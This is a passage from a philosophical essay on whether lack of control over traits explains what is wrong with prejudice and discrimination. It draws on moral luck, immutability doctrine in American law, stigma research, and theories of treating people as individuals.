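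There are other explanations of what the firm does wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that don't rely on lack of control:

- Harm: the firm sets back the applicants' interests, and may add to the disadvantages of a group that is already badly off.
- Disrespect: according to Eidelson, the firm gives the applicants' interests less weight than other people's, without any good reason.
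- Social meaning: according to Deborah Hellman, the firm demeans the applicants, because its refusal carries a meaning that comes from a history of similar refusals and because the firm has power over them.

Any of these could explain why the pill makes no difference. They could also explain why it is worse for a restaurant to refuse Black customers than to refuse Scorpios, though nobody chooses their star sign. But the explanations have problems too. For example, an employer may fire a woman out of sexism but hide the reason so well that she never finds out, and she may soon get a better job. It is hard to find a harm that would explain why firing her was wrong.

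Lack of control may still make discrimination worse. If an employer dislikes beards, a man can shave before his next interview, but someone whom many employers reject because of race cannot change their race. Lack of control would then make the wrong more serious without being the reason it is wrong.

### Unchosen traits that are relevant

The most obvious objection to the first premise is that people often bear fair burdens because of traits they did not choose. Suppose an airline rejects a would-be pilot for poor eyesight that glasses can't correct. The applicant loses the career they wanted through no fault of their own, but almost nobody would call the eyesight test unfair.

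Alan Wertheimer, also quoted by Thomsen, gives less dramatic examples. He says it isn't obviously wrong for a school to prefer a teacher whose accent the students can follow, or for a baseball team to prefer a left-handed pitcher. Even race can occasionally be relevant. Thomsen thinks the director of a historical film may reasonably prefer a white actor for the part of Napoleon, and concludes that using race is usually wrong because race is usually irrelevant.

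A defender of the control argument can reply that refusing someone a job is different from blaming them, since the airline does not consider the applicant at fault for poor eyesight. This reply successfully defends the claim that people should be blamed only for what they are responsible for. But the first premise also covers burdens, and losing a career is a burden.

The defender could drop burdens from the premise, but the argument would then no longer cover much of what people object to in racism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of a certain race because racist customers would stay away. The owner may blame nobody and may even dislike the customers' views. Most people still think the refusal is discrimination and is wrong.

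Another possibility is to treat the first premise as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Applicants do not choose their eyesight, which counts against the eyesight test, but the passengers' safety matters much more. Thomsen considers a defence of this kind and is undecided about it. I don't think it can settle the restaurant case on its own. Race does affect the restaurant's profits, and applicants have no more control over their race than over their eyesight. Someone therefore has to explain, without appealing to control, why safety justifies the eyesight test but profits earned by giving in to racist customers do not justify the refusal.

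Luck egalitarians could also answer the pilot case by saying that society owes people with poor eyesight some help, such as training for other work. That would share the burden of bad luck more fairly, and the airline could keep its eyesight test.

### The officer and the businessman

Even if the first premise covers only blame, the second has a problem. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that if we apply the Control Principle consistently, we can blame people for almost nothing.

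Nagel describes a concentration camp officer who might have lived peacefully and harmed nobody if the Nazis had never come to power. He also describes a man who lives quietly in Argentina but might have become a camp officer if he had not left Germany for business reasons in 1930. Neither man controlled German politics. We blame the officer and not the businessman, though the difference between them may depend on the businessman's move abroad.

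This is luck in one's circumstances. Nagel identifies three other kinds of luck that affect moral judgement, and the militia can illustrate them:

- Luck in results: two men throw torches onto roofs, but rain puts one of them out.
- Luck in character: one man is timid by temperament and stays at home, while another is hot-tempered and goes.
- Luck in causes: everything a man decides may have causes that go back to before he was born.

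The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Luck of Oskar Groening* applies the problem to a real defendant. Groening counted money taken from prisoners at Auschwitz, but he might never have had the opportunity if the Nazis had not come to power.

Each kind of luck reduces what we can blame people for. If we can't blame them for results, we can't blame them for their intentions either, because intentions depend on character and circumstances they did not choose. According to Nagel, the area of legitimate moral judgement shrinks to "an extensionless point".

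If people did not control their actions because they did not choose what shaped them, the control argument would fail as an objection to racism. Blaming a man for his race would still be unfair, but no more unfair than blaming him for arson. We also could not blame the racist, who did not choose his parents, his village or his temperament.

Nagel argues that such consequences don't prove the Control Principle false, because we didn't make it up just to fit a few easy cases. In new cases too, when we learn that something was outside a person's control, we feel that this is relevant. Nagel thinks the problem may have no solution.

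Some evidence suggests that people hold the principle, at least about results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery on pairs of stories that differed only in their outcomes. People who saw both stories tended to blame the two characters equally. People who saw only one blamed the character more when the outcome was worse, but almost entirely because they thought the character had been more negligent. They seem to have inferred carelessness from the harm, which suggests that they did not think bad luck in itself made anyone more blameworthy.

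### Two ways to keep the Control Principle

Zimmerman accepts the Control Principle but denies that it rules out blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes what someone is responsible for from how responsible they are. A murderer is responsible for a death and a failed murderer is not, but they may be equally blameworthy. Zimmerman extends this to circumstances. If the businessman would freely have done what the officer did, he is just as blameworthy, even though he has done nothing we can blame him for.

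This view preserves blame, but it also makes many more people blameworthy. Some of the 9,900 people outside the militia would presumably have joined if a recruiter had reached their farms. Zimmerman would have to call them as blameworthy as the men who burned the village, although they spent that day doing farm work. We would rarely know who they were, so the view does not justify accusing anyone in particular, but it still seems wrong about them. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never needed to learn how to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived under something like the Nazis, but Hanna does not think she is as culpable as a real collaborator.

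Philip Swenson tries to show that differences in circumstances are fair. Suppose Alice finds a child drowning in a river and Claire, on a similar walk, meets nobody. There is a 90% chance that Alice will rescue the child, which would earn her 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance that she won't, which would earn her 90 units of blame. Her expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Claire's is also zero, so neither had an unfair advantage before Alice acted.

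The sum works because Swenson chose numbers that cancel out. He had some reason to, since doing the right thing may deserve more praise when it is harder, and failing to do it may deserve less blame. But it would be surprising if praise and blame always balanced exactly. The encyclopedia adds that someone might fail to act without really choosing to, and still deserve blame. That person would then differ from Claire only in having had the opportunity to act.

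### Control as responsiveness to reasons

A more promising reply is that responsibility does not require control over our origins. Beach (2012) argues in *Moral Luck* that a person who did not choose her character or her range of options can still control which option she takes, and that this is the kind of control responsibility requires.

On one account of this kind of control, people control what they do if they can recognise reasons against doing it and would act on some of those reasons. Suppose one of the men who set the fires would have put down his torch if he had seen his sister in the house. He can recognise a reason to stop and act on it, so he controls his conduct in this sense, although he did not choose his temperament or the valley where he was born. A man who is pushed onto a lamp has no such control over the fire that follows.

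This restores the difference between race and arson. People's race and place of birth do not depend on how they respond to reasons, whereas people burn houses for reasons and can have reasons to stop. The second premise is then that people are not responsible for what did not depend on their ability to respond to reasons. That is enough to show that blaming people for their race is a mistake, and it still lets us blame people for arson.

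The reply also applies to people who have racist attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Adams points out that we blame people for such attitudes even when we don't think they can control them. Adams replaces the Control Principle with the condition that people are responsible for a state of mind if they are responding, consciously or not, to information rich enough for them to appreciate what is morally at stake. Solomon probably did not have that information in his village, but he would have it at the university. Some philosophers reply that we should blame people only for acting on racist attitudes or for failing to work on them, though we could still call the attitudes vicious.

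Nagel considers a reply of this kind, which he describes as an attempt to "brazen it out". He complains that it fails to explain why our lack of control over our origins seems to threaten responsibility in the first place. This complaint is fair but perhaps not decisive. We learn when to excuse people by looking at cases such as pushes, threats and ignorance, where a person either could not respond to reasons or did not have them. We could easily overgeneralize from those cases and conclude that any lack of control is an excuse.

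Even if we accept this reply, luck still affects who is blamed. The officer and the businessman may have been equally able to respond to reasons, but only the officer had to decide whether to serve in a camp. He can complain that he was unlucky to face that choice, but not that we are blaming him for being German or for the Nazis' rise to power. We are blaming him for what he did when he could have seen good reasons to refuse. The ability to see those reasons also depends partly on luck. A boy whom the militia took at the age of six, and who has heard since then that the villagers are vermin, may be able to see very few reasons to refuse. Whether he is responsible depends on which reasons he can still recognise and act on, and a court could only find that out by looking at him individually.

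## Traits that people choose or could change

The control argument fits race and place of birth. But hostility to people for their religion is an equally standard example of prejudice, and people can leave a religion. Suppose a woman converts to Islam at thirty, after reading about it for two years. An employer who despises Muslims sees her headscarf at an interview and sends her home. She chose her faith about as freely as anyone chooses anything, but hardly anyone would conclude that the employer isn't prejudiced.

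Most believers grew up in their religion, and contempt for a religion is often contempt for a people, as when the Nazis persecuted Christians who had Jewish grandparents. A defender of the control condition could cite both facts, but neither applies to converts, who chose their religion.

A better reply is that nobody can believe things at will. You couldn't make yourself believe that Paris is in Spain, even if someone offered you £1,000, and perhaps the woman can't stop believing in Islam either. But the same reasoning would put political convictions beyond our control, along with the employer's opinion of Muslims. The woman also did control whether she kept reading and wore the headscarf.

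The legal scholar Kenji Yoshino, whom Clarke (2015) quotes in *Against Immutability*, makes a similar point about laws. Jews can generally change or conceal their religion, while Black people generally can't change or conceal their race. Yoshino thinks this difference doesn't make antisemitic laws any more legitimate than racist ones.

### Acquiring a trait, dropping it and hiding it

Part of the difficulty is that people can have control over acquiring a trait, dropping it or hiding it, and they often have more control over one of these than another.

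| Trait | Acquiring it | Dropping it | Hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Upbringing for most, a choice for converts | Usually possible, sometimes at the cost of family or safety | Often possible, unless it requires visible dress |
| Accent | Mostly unchosen, in childhood | Slow and seldom complete | Hard, except by keeping quiet |
| Weight | Partly genes and illness, partly eating and exercise | Possible for some, but hard to sustain | Hardly possible in person |
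| Party | A choice, though many people follow their parents | Easy in most democracies | Easy for those who don't campaign |
| Criminal record | Result of a choice, if the conviction was correct | Usually impossible | Possible until somebody checks |

An accent and a criminal record are almost opposites, so which one is more controllable depends on the kind of control we mean.

Whether we should blame someone for a trait depends partly on how they acquired it. But when an employer defends a penalty as an incentive, it matters whether people can drop the trait, because there is no point in pressing them to change what they can't. Clarke notes that even when a trait is changeable, people rarely check whether discrimination changes anyone's behaviour.

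Being able to hide a trait affects how often someone meets hostility over it. The Polarization Research Lab points out that a person's party, unlike their race, isn't apparent unless they disclose it. A Republican in an office full of Democrats can avoid hostility by not mentioning politics. That doesn't make the hostility fair when it does happen, and keeping quiet for thirty years is also a burden.

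Some American courts have let employers forbid long hair for men but not for women, reasoning that hair length is not an immutable trait. But a man's ability to cut his hair doesn't explain why his employer should be able to make him do so when women may keep theirs long. Clarke thinks that letting governments penalise irrelevant traits because people can change them would justify forcing everyone to conform.

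### The courts' repair

Under the old test, a trait counted as immutable if people did not choose it or could not change it. Even in American constitutional law, immutability alone never decided which groups received special protection. The U.S. Supreme Court has given such protection to resident foreigners, though some of them can become citizens. In a case about police officers who had to retire at fifty, it refused the same protection to older people, though nobody controls their age.

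The old test also worked badly for gay people. In the 1980s and 1990s, most courts that considered the question upheld laws that disadvantaged gay people, partly because judges saw homosexuality as behaviour that people could change.

Perry Watkins, a soldier who had always been open about being gay, sued the army when it refused to let him re-enlist. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1989 because the army had gone back on its earlier practice of letting him re-enlist. Judge William Norris agreed with the result but wanted a broader ruling. He thought a trait could count as immutable if it was "so central to a person's identity" that penalising someone for refusing to change it would be abhorrent, however easy the change might be. He also asked whether heterosexuals feel able to change their own orientation.

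Some American legal tests protect both traits that people cannot change and traits so fundamental that no one should have to change them. An immigration board used a test of this kind for asylum in 1985, and the supreme courts of California, Connecticut, Iowa and New Mexico later applied the idea to sexual orientation. Clarke calls the second half of the test "the new immutability".

This handles the convert's case well, because she could give up Islam but nobody should make her do so to get a job. However, it replaces a factual question about what she can change with a moral one about what others may ask of her. It also makes "immutable" a confusing word, since it now covers things that people can change.

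Clarke's main objection is that the new test hides the moral judgement that decides the case. Norris remarked that nobody could seriously claim special protection for burglars. Even if a burglar sincerely said that burglary was who he is, a court would turn him down, presumably because burglary harms people. The court would then be relying on harm rather than identity. Aggression and a taste for risk can also be central to someone's personality, and employers restrain both all the time.

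In its 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, the Supreme Court called sexual orientation "both a normal expression of human sexuality and immutable". Clarke thinks the claim that it is normal is essential to the argument. Someone who thinks homosexuality is harmful would not change their mind on hearing that it is important to gay people.

Any test of which traits deserve protection needs a moral judgement, so needing one isn't a decisive objection to a test based on identity. The complaint that judges who talk about identity don't have to state or defend that judgement seems fair.

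The test also leaves out people who are ashamed of a trait or don't think it matters much. In the 1989 debate on the Americans with Disabilities Act, Senator Jesse Helms objected that employers could not ask whether an applicant had HIV. He said that most people with the virus did things that most Americans found abhorrent. Senator Ted Kennedy submitted a statement calling for compassion. The law covered HIV in the end, but the case for covering it did not depend on anyone treasuring the virus as part of their identity.

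Clarke gives HIV as an example of a condition that even the combined test might not protect. That depends on which kind of control judges consider. An incurable infection passes if they ask whether people can get rid of it, but may fail if they ask how people acquired it. Weight is a clearer example. Many judges think people can lose weight, and most heavy people would rather lose it than defend it as part of themselves, so the test may not protect them even if employers treat them very badly.

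Protecting traits because they are important is also odd. One usual reason for ignoring race in hiring is that it isn't important to how well someone does the job. Some people of mixed descent say that race matters little to their identity, but an employer who rejects them because of their race still wrongs them. The combined test can still protect them, since they can't change their race, but the appeal to identity adds nothing.

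It is also unclear what counts as part of a person's identity. The law professor Jed Rubenfeld observes that people could describe almost any action as part of defining themselves. According to Clarke, judges who worry about this tend to refuse protection to new groups. Judges in obesity cases have reasoned that if weight is central to personality, so is every other feature of a person's appearance.

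### Social salience

Another approach is to look at a trait's role in social life, regardless of whether people can control it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that a trait can be a ground of discrimination only if it is socially salient. A trait is socially salient if it influences how people deal with one another across many areas of life, such as work, shopping, policing and politics. Race, sex and religion meet this condition, but eye colour does not, even if a few employers have strange views about it.

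Religion belongs with race because both are socially salient, meaning that they affect how people are treated in many areas of life. Whether people can control a trait doesn't explain this grouping. A convert may meet the same hostility from employers, landlords, shopkeepers and border guards, and the harm accumulates, whereas someone rejected by one eccentric manager for having green eyes can apply elsewhere. Salience also applies to both sides of a social division, so an employer can discriminate against men as well as women.

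The test depends on the time and place. The political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood cite a 2009 survey in which only 9% of married couples consisted of a Democrat and a Republican. Party probably counts as salient in the United States today, though it probably wouldn't in a society where it mattered only on election day. There is no obvious point at which a trait becomes salient, and in many countries people could argue either way about weight and accent.

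A salient trait can also be a good reason for treating someone differently. A criminal record is salient because it affects job applications, tenancies and visas, but a bank may still have a good reason not to hire a convicted embezzler as a cashier. Lippert-Rasmussen includes salience in his definition of discrimination, and on that definition discrimination is a sign of wrongdoing but not a sure one. The definition may also be too narrow. If a manager fires a woman because of her green eyes, it seems natural to say that he discriminated against her, even if almost no one else treats people differently because of their eye color.

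A stricter alternative counts only traits that mark out disadvantaged groups. It would not protect men or white people, which some philosophers accept and others find implausible. Low intelligence is correlated with poverty, so this alternative would also imply that a university that selects for intelligence is discriminating against a disadvantaged group, which most people would not call discrimination.

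Salience belongs in a theory of discrimination, not of prejudice. A man who decides without evidence that green-eyed people are thieves, and refuses to reconsider, is prejudiced by the faulty-reasoning definition even if nobody else shares his belief.

### Perceived control and blame

Control still affects how people react to one another. In 1988 the psychologists Bernard Weiner, Raymond Perry and Jamie Magnusson asked people about ten stigmas (discrediting conditions or behaviours), including blindness, cancer, obesity, drug abuse and child abuse. Participants thought people could not help getting the physical conditions, and they felt pity and little anger and were willing to help. They thought people could control whether they became drug or child abusers, and reacted with more anger and less pity. In a second experiment the researchers varied what participants believed about the causes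 of the stigmas.

Yeung and Feldman repeated the second experiment online with 804 Americans and found the same general pattern. They measured effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside. The difference between physical and mental or behavioural stigmas accounted for at least 35% on every measure. That is a very large effect, but cancer and child abuse differ in many ways besides how much control people have over them, most obviously because child abuse has a victim.

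Varying how much control people seemed to have is a cleaner test. Greater perceived control raised blame and anger and lowered sympathy and willingness to help, but the smallest of these effects accounted for only about 3% of the variation. So perceived control does change how people react, though by much less than one might expect from the 35% figure.

In *The Relative Understanding of Stigma About Health (RUSH) Study*, Zell, Thorp and Thompson (2025) asked 1,096 American adults how far people can control each of 36 conditions and behaviours, and how much stigma society attaches to each. Those rated as more controllable tended to be rated as more stigmatised. The correlation was 0.62, so differences in the control ratings accounted for about 39% of the differences in the stigma ratings.

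The individual ratings are stranger than the correlation suggests. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated obesity 2.10 for control and sexually abusing a child 1.86. It is hard to believe they thought abusers had less control over the abuse than fat people have over their weight, so perhaps some of them read "control" as the ability to manage a condition over the years. Diabetes scored 1.76 for control and only 1.44 for stigma, while schizophrenia scored 0.96 for control and 2.12 for stigma. Evidently people can attach considerable stigma to something they think a person can't help. Participants were also reporting the stigma they saw around them, which may differ from what they felt themselves.

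### Experiments on weight

Weight is a good subject for experiments because its causes are mixed, so researchers can emphasise different ones without lying. In a 1994 paper, the social psychologist Christian Crandall reported giving students a message about the role of genes and metabolism in weight. Students who read it expressed less dislike of fat people than students who read about something else.

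Later results are mostly in the same direction. *Assessing Weight Stigma Interventions*, a 2025 review of randomised trials, found nine studies that gave members of the public evidence that weight is not simply a matter of willpower. Seven reported less bias, and two found no change. One of those two used an hour-long interactive slideshow, so short messages don't explain both failures.

The evidence is weaker for automatic reactions. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, a 2024 paper, reports one experiment in which calling obesity uncontrollable made people's automatic attitudes less negative but did not change their automatic stereotypes. In another, calling obesity controllable made both worse, but calling it uncontrollable did not improve either.

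In *Does Control-Related Information Attenuate Biased Self-Control and Moral Perceptions Based on Weight?*, Timbs and Maranges (2025) tested whether people would judge a heavy woman more favorably if they learned that a disorder had caused her weight gain. They showed 211 people a photograph of the woman. Half read that she had gained weight because of a metabolic disorder, and half read that she had a melanin disorder unrelated to her weight. On a scale from 1 to 7, her self-control was rated 4.36 on average with the metabolic disorder and 4.23 with the melanin disorder. The average ratings of her moral character were 5.17 and 5.15, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the gap in moral character was only 0.02 standard deviations.

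This doesn't prove that a bias survived the explanation, because the experiment had no thinner woman for comparison, and an unbiased person would also give the woman the same ratings in both versions. The second experiment, with 311 people, included a thinner woman. Participants thought the heavier woman had less self-control, and they still judged the two women's characters differently when given evidence that the heavier woman had plenty of it. One explanation is that people form such impressions automatically and don't revise them when they learn more.

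### Which prejudices people find acceptable

Besides control, social acceptability makes people comfortable with disliking a group. In 2002 Crandall, Amy Eshleman and Laurie O'Brien asked students how acceptable it was to have negative feelings about each of 105 groups. Other students reported their own feelings about the same groups. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.96, which is about as high as correlations in psychology get. McDonald and Crandall (2015) likewise write in *Social norms and social influence* that the prejudices people report match what is socially appropriate almost perfectly.

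The students thought it fine to dislike rapists, terrorists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, and not at all fine to dislike blind or deaf people. A rule about harm fits their judgments better than a rule about choice, because they also disapproved of prejudice against farmers and librarians, who chose their jobs but don't hurt people as rapists and terrorists do. The correlation can't show whether the students had absorbed the norms around them or thought that everyone shared their own feelings.

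Party affiliation is a harder case because people choose it and disagree sharply about whether it does harm. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood compared hostility over party with hostility over race. They first tested how quickly about 2,000 American adults could pair each group with words such as "wonderful" and "terrible". Psychologists take quicker pairings as a sign of automatic liking or dislike. The average scores of Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.95 standard deviations on the party test, while those of Black and white participants differed by 0.61 standard deviations on the race test.

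Another 1,021 people chose which of two school leavers should get a scholarship. Some of them chose between a candidate who had led the Young Democrats and one who had led the Young Republicans. About 80% of the Democrats and Republicans chose the candidate from their own party, and grades made no significant difference. Even when the Republican candidate had better grades, a Democrat had only a 30% chance of choosing him.

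Other participants chose between a Black and a white candidate. Among Black participants, 73% picked the Black candidate. Among white participants, only 44% picked the white one, and grades did affect their choices.

This is roughly what we would expect if people felt free to punish others for choices but not for accidents of birth. Iyengar and Westwood explain it differently, arguing that strong norms restrain people from expressing racial hostility, while no such norms protect political opponents, whom politicians openly encourage their supporters to despise.

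The experiments can't separate these explanations, because party differs from race in several ways. People choose their party, norms allow others to attack it, and it reveals something about their opinions. Someone who thinks the other party's policies are cruel has a reason, good or bad, to doubt a student who led its youth branch. An experiment that described some candidates as raised in the party and others as converts to it would come closer to testing whether choice matters. White participants may also have been careful about their choices in the race task, so those choices don't show that they had no racial bias.

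### "Born this way"

Telling the public that gay people are born gay should help reduce prejudice if people blame others less for what they can't control. But when Guy Boysen and David Vogel (2007) gave students evidence of biological causes of homosexuality, those without favourable attitudes to gay people, who most needed persuading, found it less convincing than those who already had favourable attitudes.

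The slogan may also combine ideas that have opposite effects. Nick Haslam and Sheri Levy (2006) surveyed about 1,000 people, in three samples, on their beliefs about homosexuality. People who thought it was biological and unchangeable tended to be less hostile to gay people. Those who thought gay people were a sharply distinct kind of person, with defining features, tended to be more hostile. A survey can measure these beliefs separately, but someone who hears "they're born that way" could easily adopt both. The surveys can't show whether the beliefs caused the hostility or the hostility came first.

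Experiments on mental illness have found similarly mixed effects. Erlend Kvaale and colleagues (2013) combined many experiments in which people read biological or genetic explanations of psychological problems. The explanations reduced blame by about a third of a standard deviation. They also increased pessimism about recovery by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and may have made patients seem more dangerous. They generally did not make people more willing to live or work near someone with such a problem.

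*Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* cites a finding by Joslyn and Haider-Markel that people who accept a genetic explanation for weight are more sympathetic and more opposed to discriminatory policies. This is a correlation, and sympathetic people may find the genetic explanation more attractive.

Clarke gives a legal example of how belief in a fixed nature can hurt people. Before 2003, when states could still make gay sex a crime, some American courts treated being gay as an inescapable fact about a person. Without requiring evidence of anything the person had done, they inferred that anyone who identified as gay or admitted belonging to a gay organisation had broken the law and would do so again. Clarke worries that calling a criminal record central to someone's personality would similarly encourage employers to think that former offenders will always offend.

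Racists rarely think that people choose their race. Many believe that race fixes a person's character for life, and that belief is a large part of what is wrong with their view.

### Why what people accept is not always fair

The question of control arises in bail decisions because a court may use facts about defendants to predict whether they will commit another crime. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about software that makes such predictions. They asked whether it was fair to use various facts, such as the criminal history of the defendant or of the defendant's friends and family. They also asked about eight properties of each fact, including its relevance, its reliability, and whether the defendant had chosen it.

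The researchers could use a person's answers about the eight properties to predict, with more than 85% accuracy, whether that person would call the use of a fact fair. Choice was only one of the eight, so the figure does not show that choice alone would predict much. For example, someone might object to using a brother's convictions to judge a defendant both because the defendant didn't choose his brother and because the convictions are weak evidence about the defendant.

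Findings like these have some bearing on what is fair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers test moral theories of discrimination against ordinary intuitions, and it is better to survey those intuitions than to guess at them. If nearly everyone objected to using unchosen facts about people, defenders of a theory that ignored whether people control their traits would need to explain that objection.

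But people's sense of what is acceptable also follows the norms around them, and norms can be unjust. A survey of white people in Mississippi in 1930 would presumably have found wide acceptance of racial prejudice, and few people now would take that as evidence that the prejudice was fair. Likewise, if people today report more hostility to fat people or to the other political party than they would dare to express about race, that isn't evidence that the hostility is fair.

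Dislike can also distort judgements about what people control. Clarke cites research on what psychologists call blame validation, the tendency of people who have already condemned someone to exaggerate how much that person intended and caused. An employer who dislikes fat people may therefore decide that they could all lose weight if they tried, and then give this as the reason for disliking them. Similarly, an outsider who already hates the militia is likely to overestimate how easily its conscripts could have refused to go.

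## What it means to treat a person as an individual

People who lose a job or a flat because of a stereotype often complain that they were judged by their group, not as individuals. A convert to Islam can make this complaint as readily as a Black applicant can, even though only the convert chose to join the group, so the complaint might explain what is wrong with prejudice against both chosen and unchosen traits. But it isn't obvious what treating someone as an individual involves.

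*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) begins with a protest in Philadelphia in 1965. The managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter popular with rowdy gay teenagers, told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. More than 150 people came to a sit-in, and police arrested three teenagers. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, wrote in its leaflets that it cared about "the worth of an individual" and how that person behaved. Dewey's could have thrown out customers who misbehaved and served everyone else. According to Beeghly, the protesters' complaint would stand even if gay teenagers were rowdier on average.

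### Why "never generalise" is too simple

Read most simply, treating people as individuals would rule out every judgement based on generalisations about a group, including judgements based on exam marks. An employer who prefers an applicant with 85% in an accounting exam to one with 50% assumes that people with high marks usually keep better accounts. The applicant with 85% belongs to the group of people who scored 85%, some of whom are bad at office work. Similarly, an employer who trusts a glowing reference assumes that people whose old bosses praise them usually work well.

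The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who defends many general rules, calls generalisation "an unavoidable feature of our decision-making existence" in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, quote his remark that an apparently individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". An employer who interviews an applicant as well as considering their mark and reference is still comparing them with a group, though a narrower one.

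Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, replies that an engineering degree differs from a statistic about smokers or people from a poor neighbourhood. The degree shows something this applicant has done and can do, while the neighbourhood figure may have nothing to do with their work. The difference is real, but both kinds of evidence rely on generalisations. An employer who hires the engineer still assumes that people who pass engineering exams can usually do engineering. We need to know why relying on some generalisations seems fairer to a person than relying on others.

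Beeghly also raises a moral objection to any theory on which all judgements by group membership are wrong. A five-year-old who loses her mother in a crowded grocery shop sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. She has stereotyped a stranger, in Beeghly's sense, but has done nothing wrong. Such a theory leaves no difference between stereotyping and wrongful stereotyping, which Beeghly calls the problem of absurdity.

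One way to avoid the problem is to say that we may treat people as examples of a type, but not *merely* as examples of a type. Beeghly suggests that treating someone merely as an example could mean holding a view of them that resists change. The child would not be doing this, because she would happily learn more about the person in the uniform. Unfortunately, neither would a waiter at Dewey's who called a teenager a troublemaker but would have changed his mind if they had met outside work.

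Beeghly concludes that the complaint explains only some wrongful stereotyping and always needs support from another moral objection. For example, an employer might avoid hiring women of childbearing age because they may take maternity leave. Lever argues in *Statistical Discrimination* (2016) that, for a feminist, the trouble is that women are penalized for their fertility, although they generally get pregnant by having sex with men. She does not locate the trouble in the employer's using statistics or forgetting that some women don't want children. Her objection would apply even if the employer had interviewed each woman for an hour.

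Beeghly's 2025 book, *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, extends this conclusion into a view called radical pluralism. Wrongful stereotyping may involve prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality, a loss of freedom or a failure to treat people as individuals. These wrongs often occur together, but none is present in every case. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, finds the view compelling but doubts it can settle disputes. If one politician stereotypes another, supporters may deny that this is disrespectful, or say that the benefits outweigh the disrespect, and a list of possible wrongs won't change their minds. This is a fair worry, though a simpler theory that gets the cases wrong wouldn't settle disputes correctly either.

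### Using the information available

More careful accounts of the complaint allow generalisations under certain conditions. An invented case helps to compare these accounts. Mara, who is 23, applies for a bookkeeping job at a small firm. The owner has read that 40% of employees under 25 leave within a year, compared with 15% of older ones, and rejects Mara on seeing her date of birth, without reading her file. The file shows that she has worked at the same bakery every weekend for five years.

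In a 2011 article that Beeghly quotes, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment takes into account all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. The owner fails this test because reading the file would have taken five minutes. If Mara had sent only her name and date of birth, and the owner had no practical way to learn more, the same rejection would pass.

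An owner who reads the file and gives it proper weight can also pass, even if the age figure still tips the decision. Scholes suggests that a group statistic seems to lose relevance once the employer knows the applicant's own work record. That may be true of some records, but people under 25 with a steady weekend job might still leave more often than older people with one. If so, Mara's age remains relevant, and Lippert-Rasmussen's condition requires the owner to consider it. An employer who refuses on principle to look at applicants' ages would then fail to treat them as individuals, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by that complaint.

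If the 40% figure is false, whether the owner treated Mara as an individual depends on what the owner could reasonably have found out. An owner misled by a respectable trade report may have done so, but one who invented the figure after two bad hires has not. The same standard applies to traits Mara chose. Suppose the owner rejects her for having spent a year travelling, because people who have done that often leave. The owner must still consider the rest of the available information, just as with her age.

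Beeghly tests the condition on a man who rides past Dewey's on a bus and silently calls the protesters "degenerate pedophiles". He grew up in a sect that taught him this and kept other information from him, and he can't get off the bus to talk to anyone. The more isolated he is, the stronger the case that he has used all the information reasonably available to him. Under the condition, he would then be treating the protesters as individuals, but Beeghly thinks he clearly wrongs them.

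Beeghly also imagines a woman called Fatima who forms an opinion about a cup in her cupboard without using all the relevant information she could easily get. She has failed to treat the cup as an individual, but nobody would call this a moral failing. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote a similar objection from Benjamin Eidelson, who thinks Lippert-Rasmussen has turned a complaint about how we relate to people into a general demand for careful thinking. Lippert-Rasmussen can accept much of this, because he doesn't think failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself. He thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does.

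### Giving weight to people's own choices

Eidelson (2020) distinguishes two senses of treating people as individuals. In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, as the football manager Harry Redknapp did with each player's training. A town could treat dogs as individuals in this sense by testing each one instead of banning certain breeds. In the thick sense, it means respecting people's individuality, which we don't owe to dogs.

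According to Eidelson, people are individuals in the thick sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can reflect on what they want and shape their own lives. Physical separateness isn't what matters, since we regard conjoined twins as two individuals, each with a will of her own. Eidelson therefore proposes two conditions for treating someone as an individual:

- The character condition: give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person's own choices have shaped their life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
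- The agency condition: predict the person's choices in a way that leaves room for them to choose differently.

Eidelson (2013) says explicitly in *Treating People as Individuals* that neither condition forbids generalising. The owner breaks the character condition by ignoring Mara's five years at the bakery, which resulted from her own choices. There would be no breach if the owner had no way of learning about those years. An honest mistake about the 40% figure need not be a breach either, as long as the owner gives Mara's record reasonable weight.

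The agency condition depends on how the owner thinks about the figure. The thought "Many people her age leave, so she might" allows for Mara deciding to stay, but an owner who thinks "People her age can't commit to anything" has ruled that out and breaks the condition, even after reading every page of the file. In a similar example from Beeghly, someone guesses that a woman at a party will pick up a baby. The guess disparages her ability to choose if it is based on the belief that biology leaves her no choice, but not if it is based on the belief that women tend to love babies.

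Whether the owner objects to Mara's travels or to her age now makes some difference. Unlike her age, a year abroad may be evidence of what Mara has made of her life. An owner who objected to her travels would be considering the right kind of evidence, but would still violate the character condition by ignoring the bakery.

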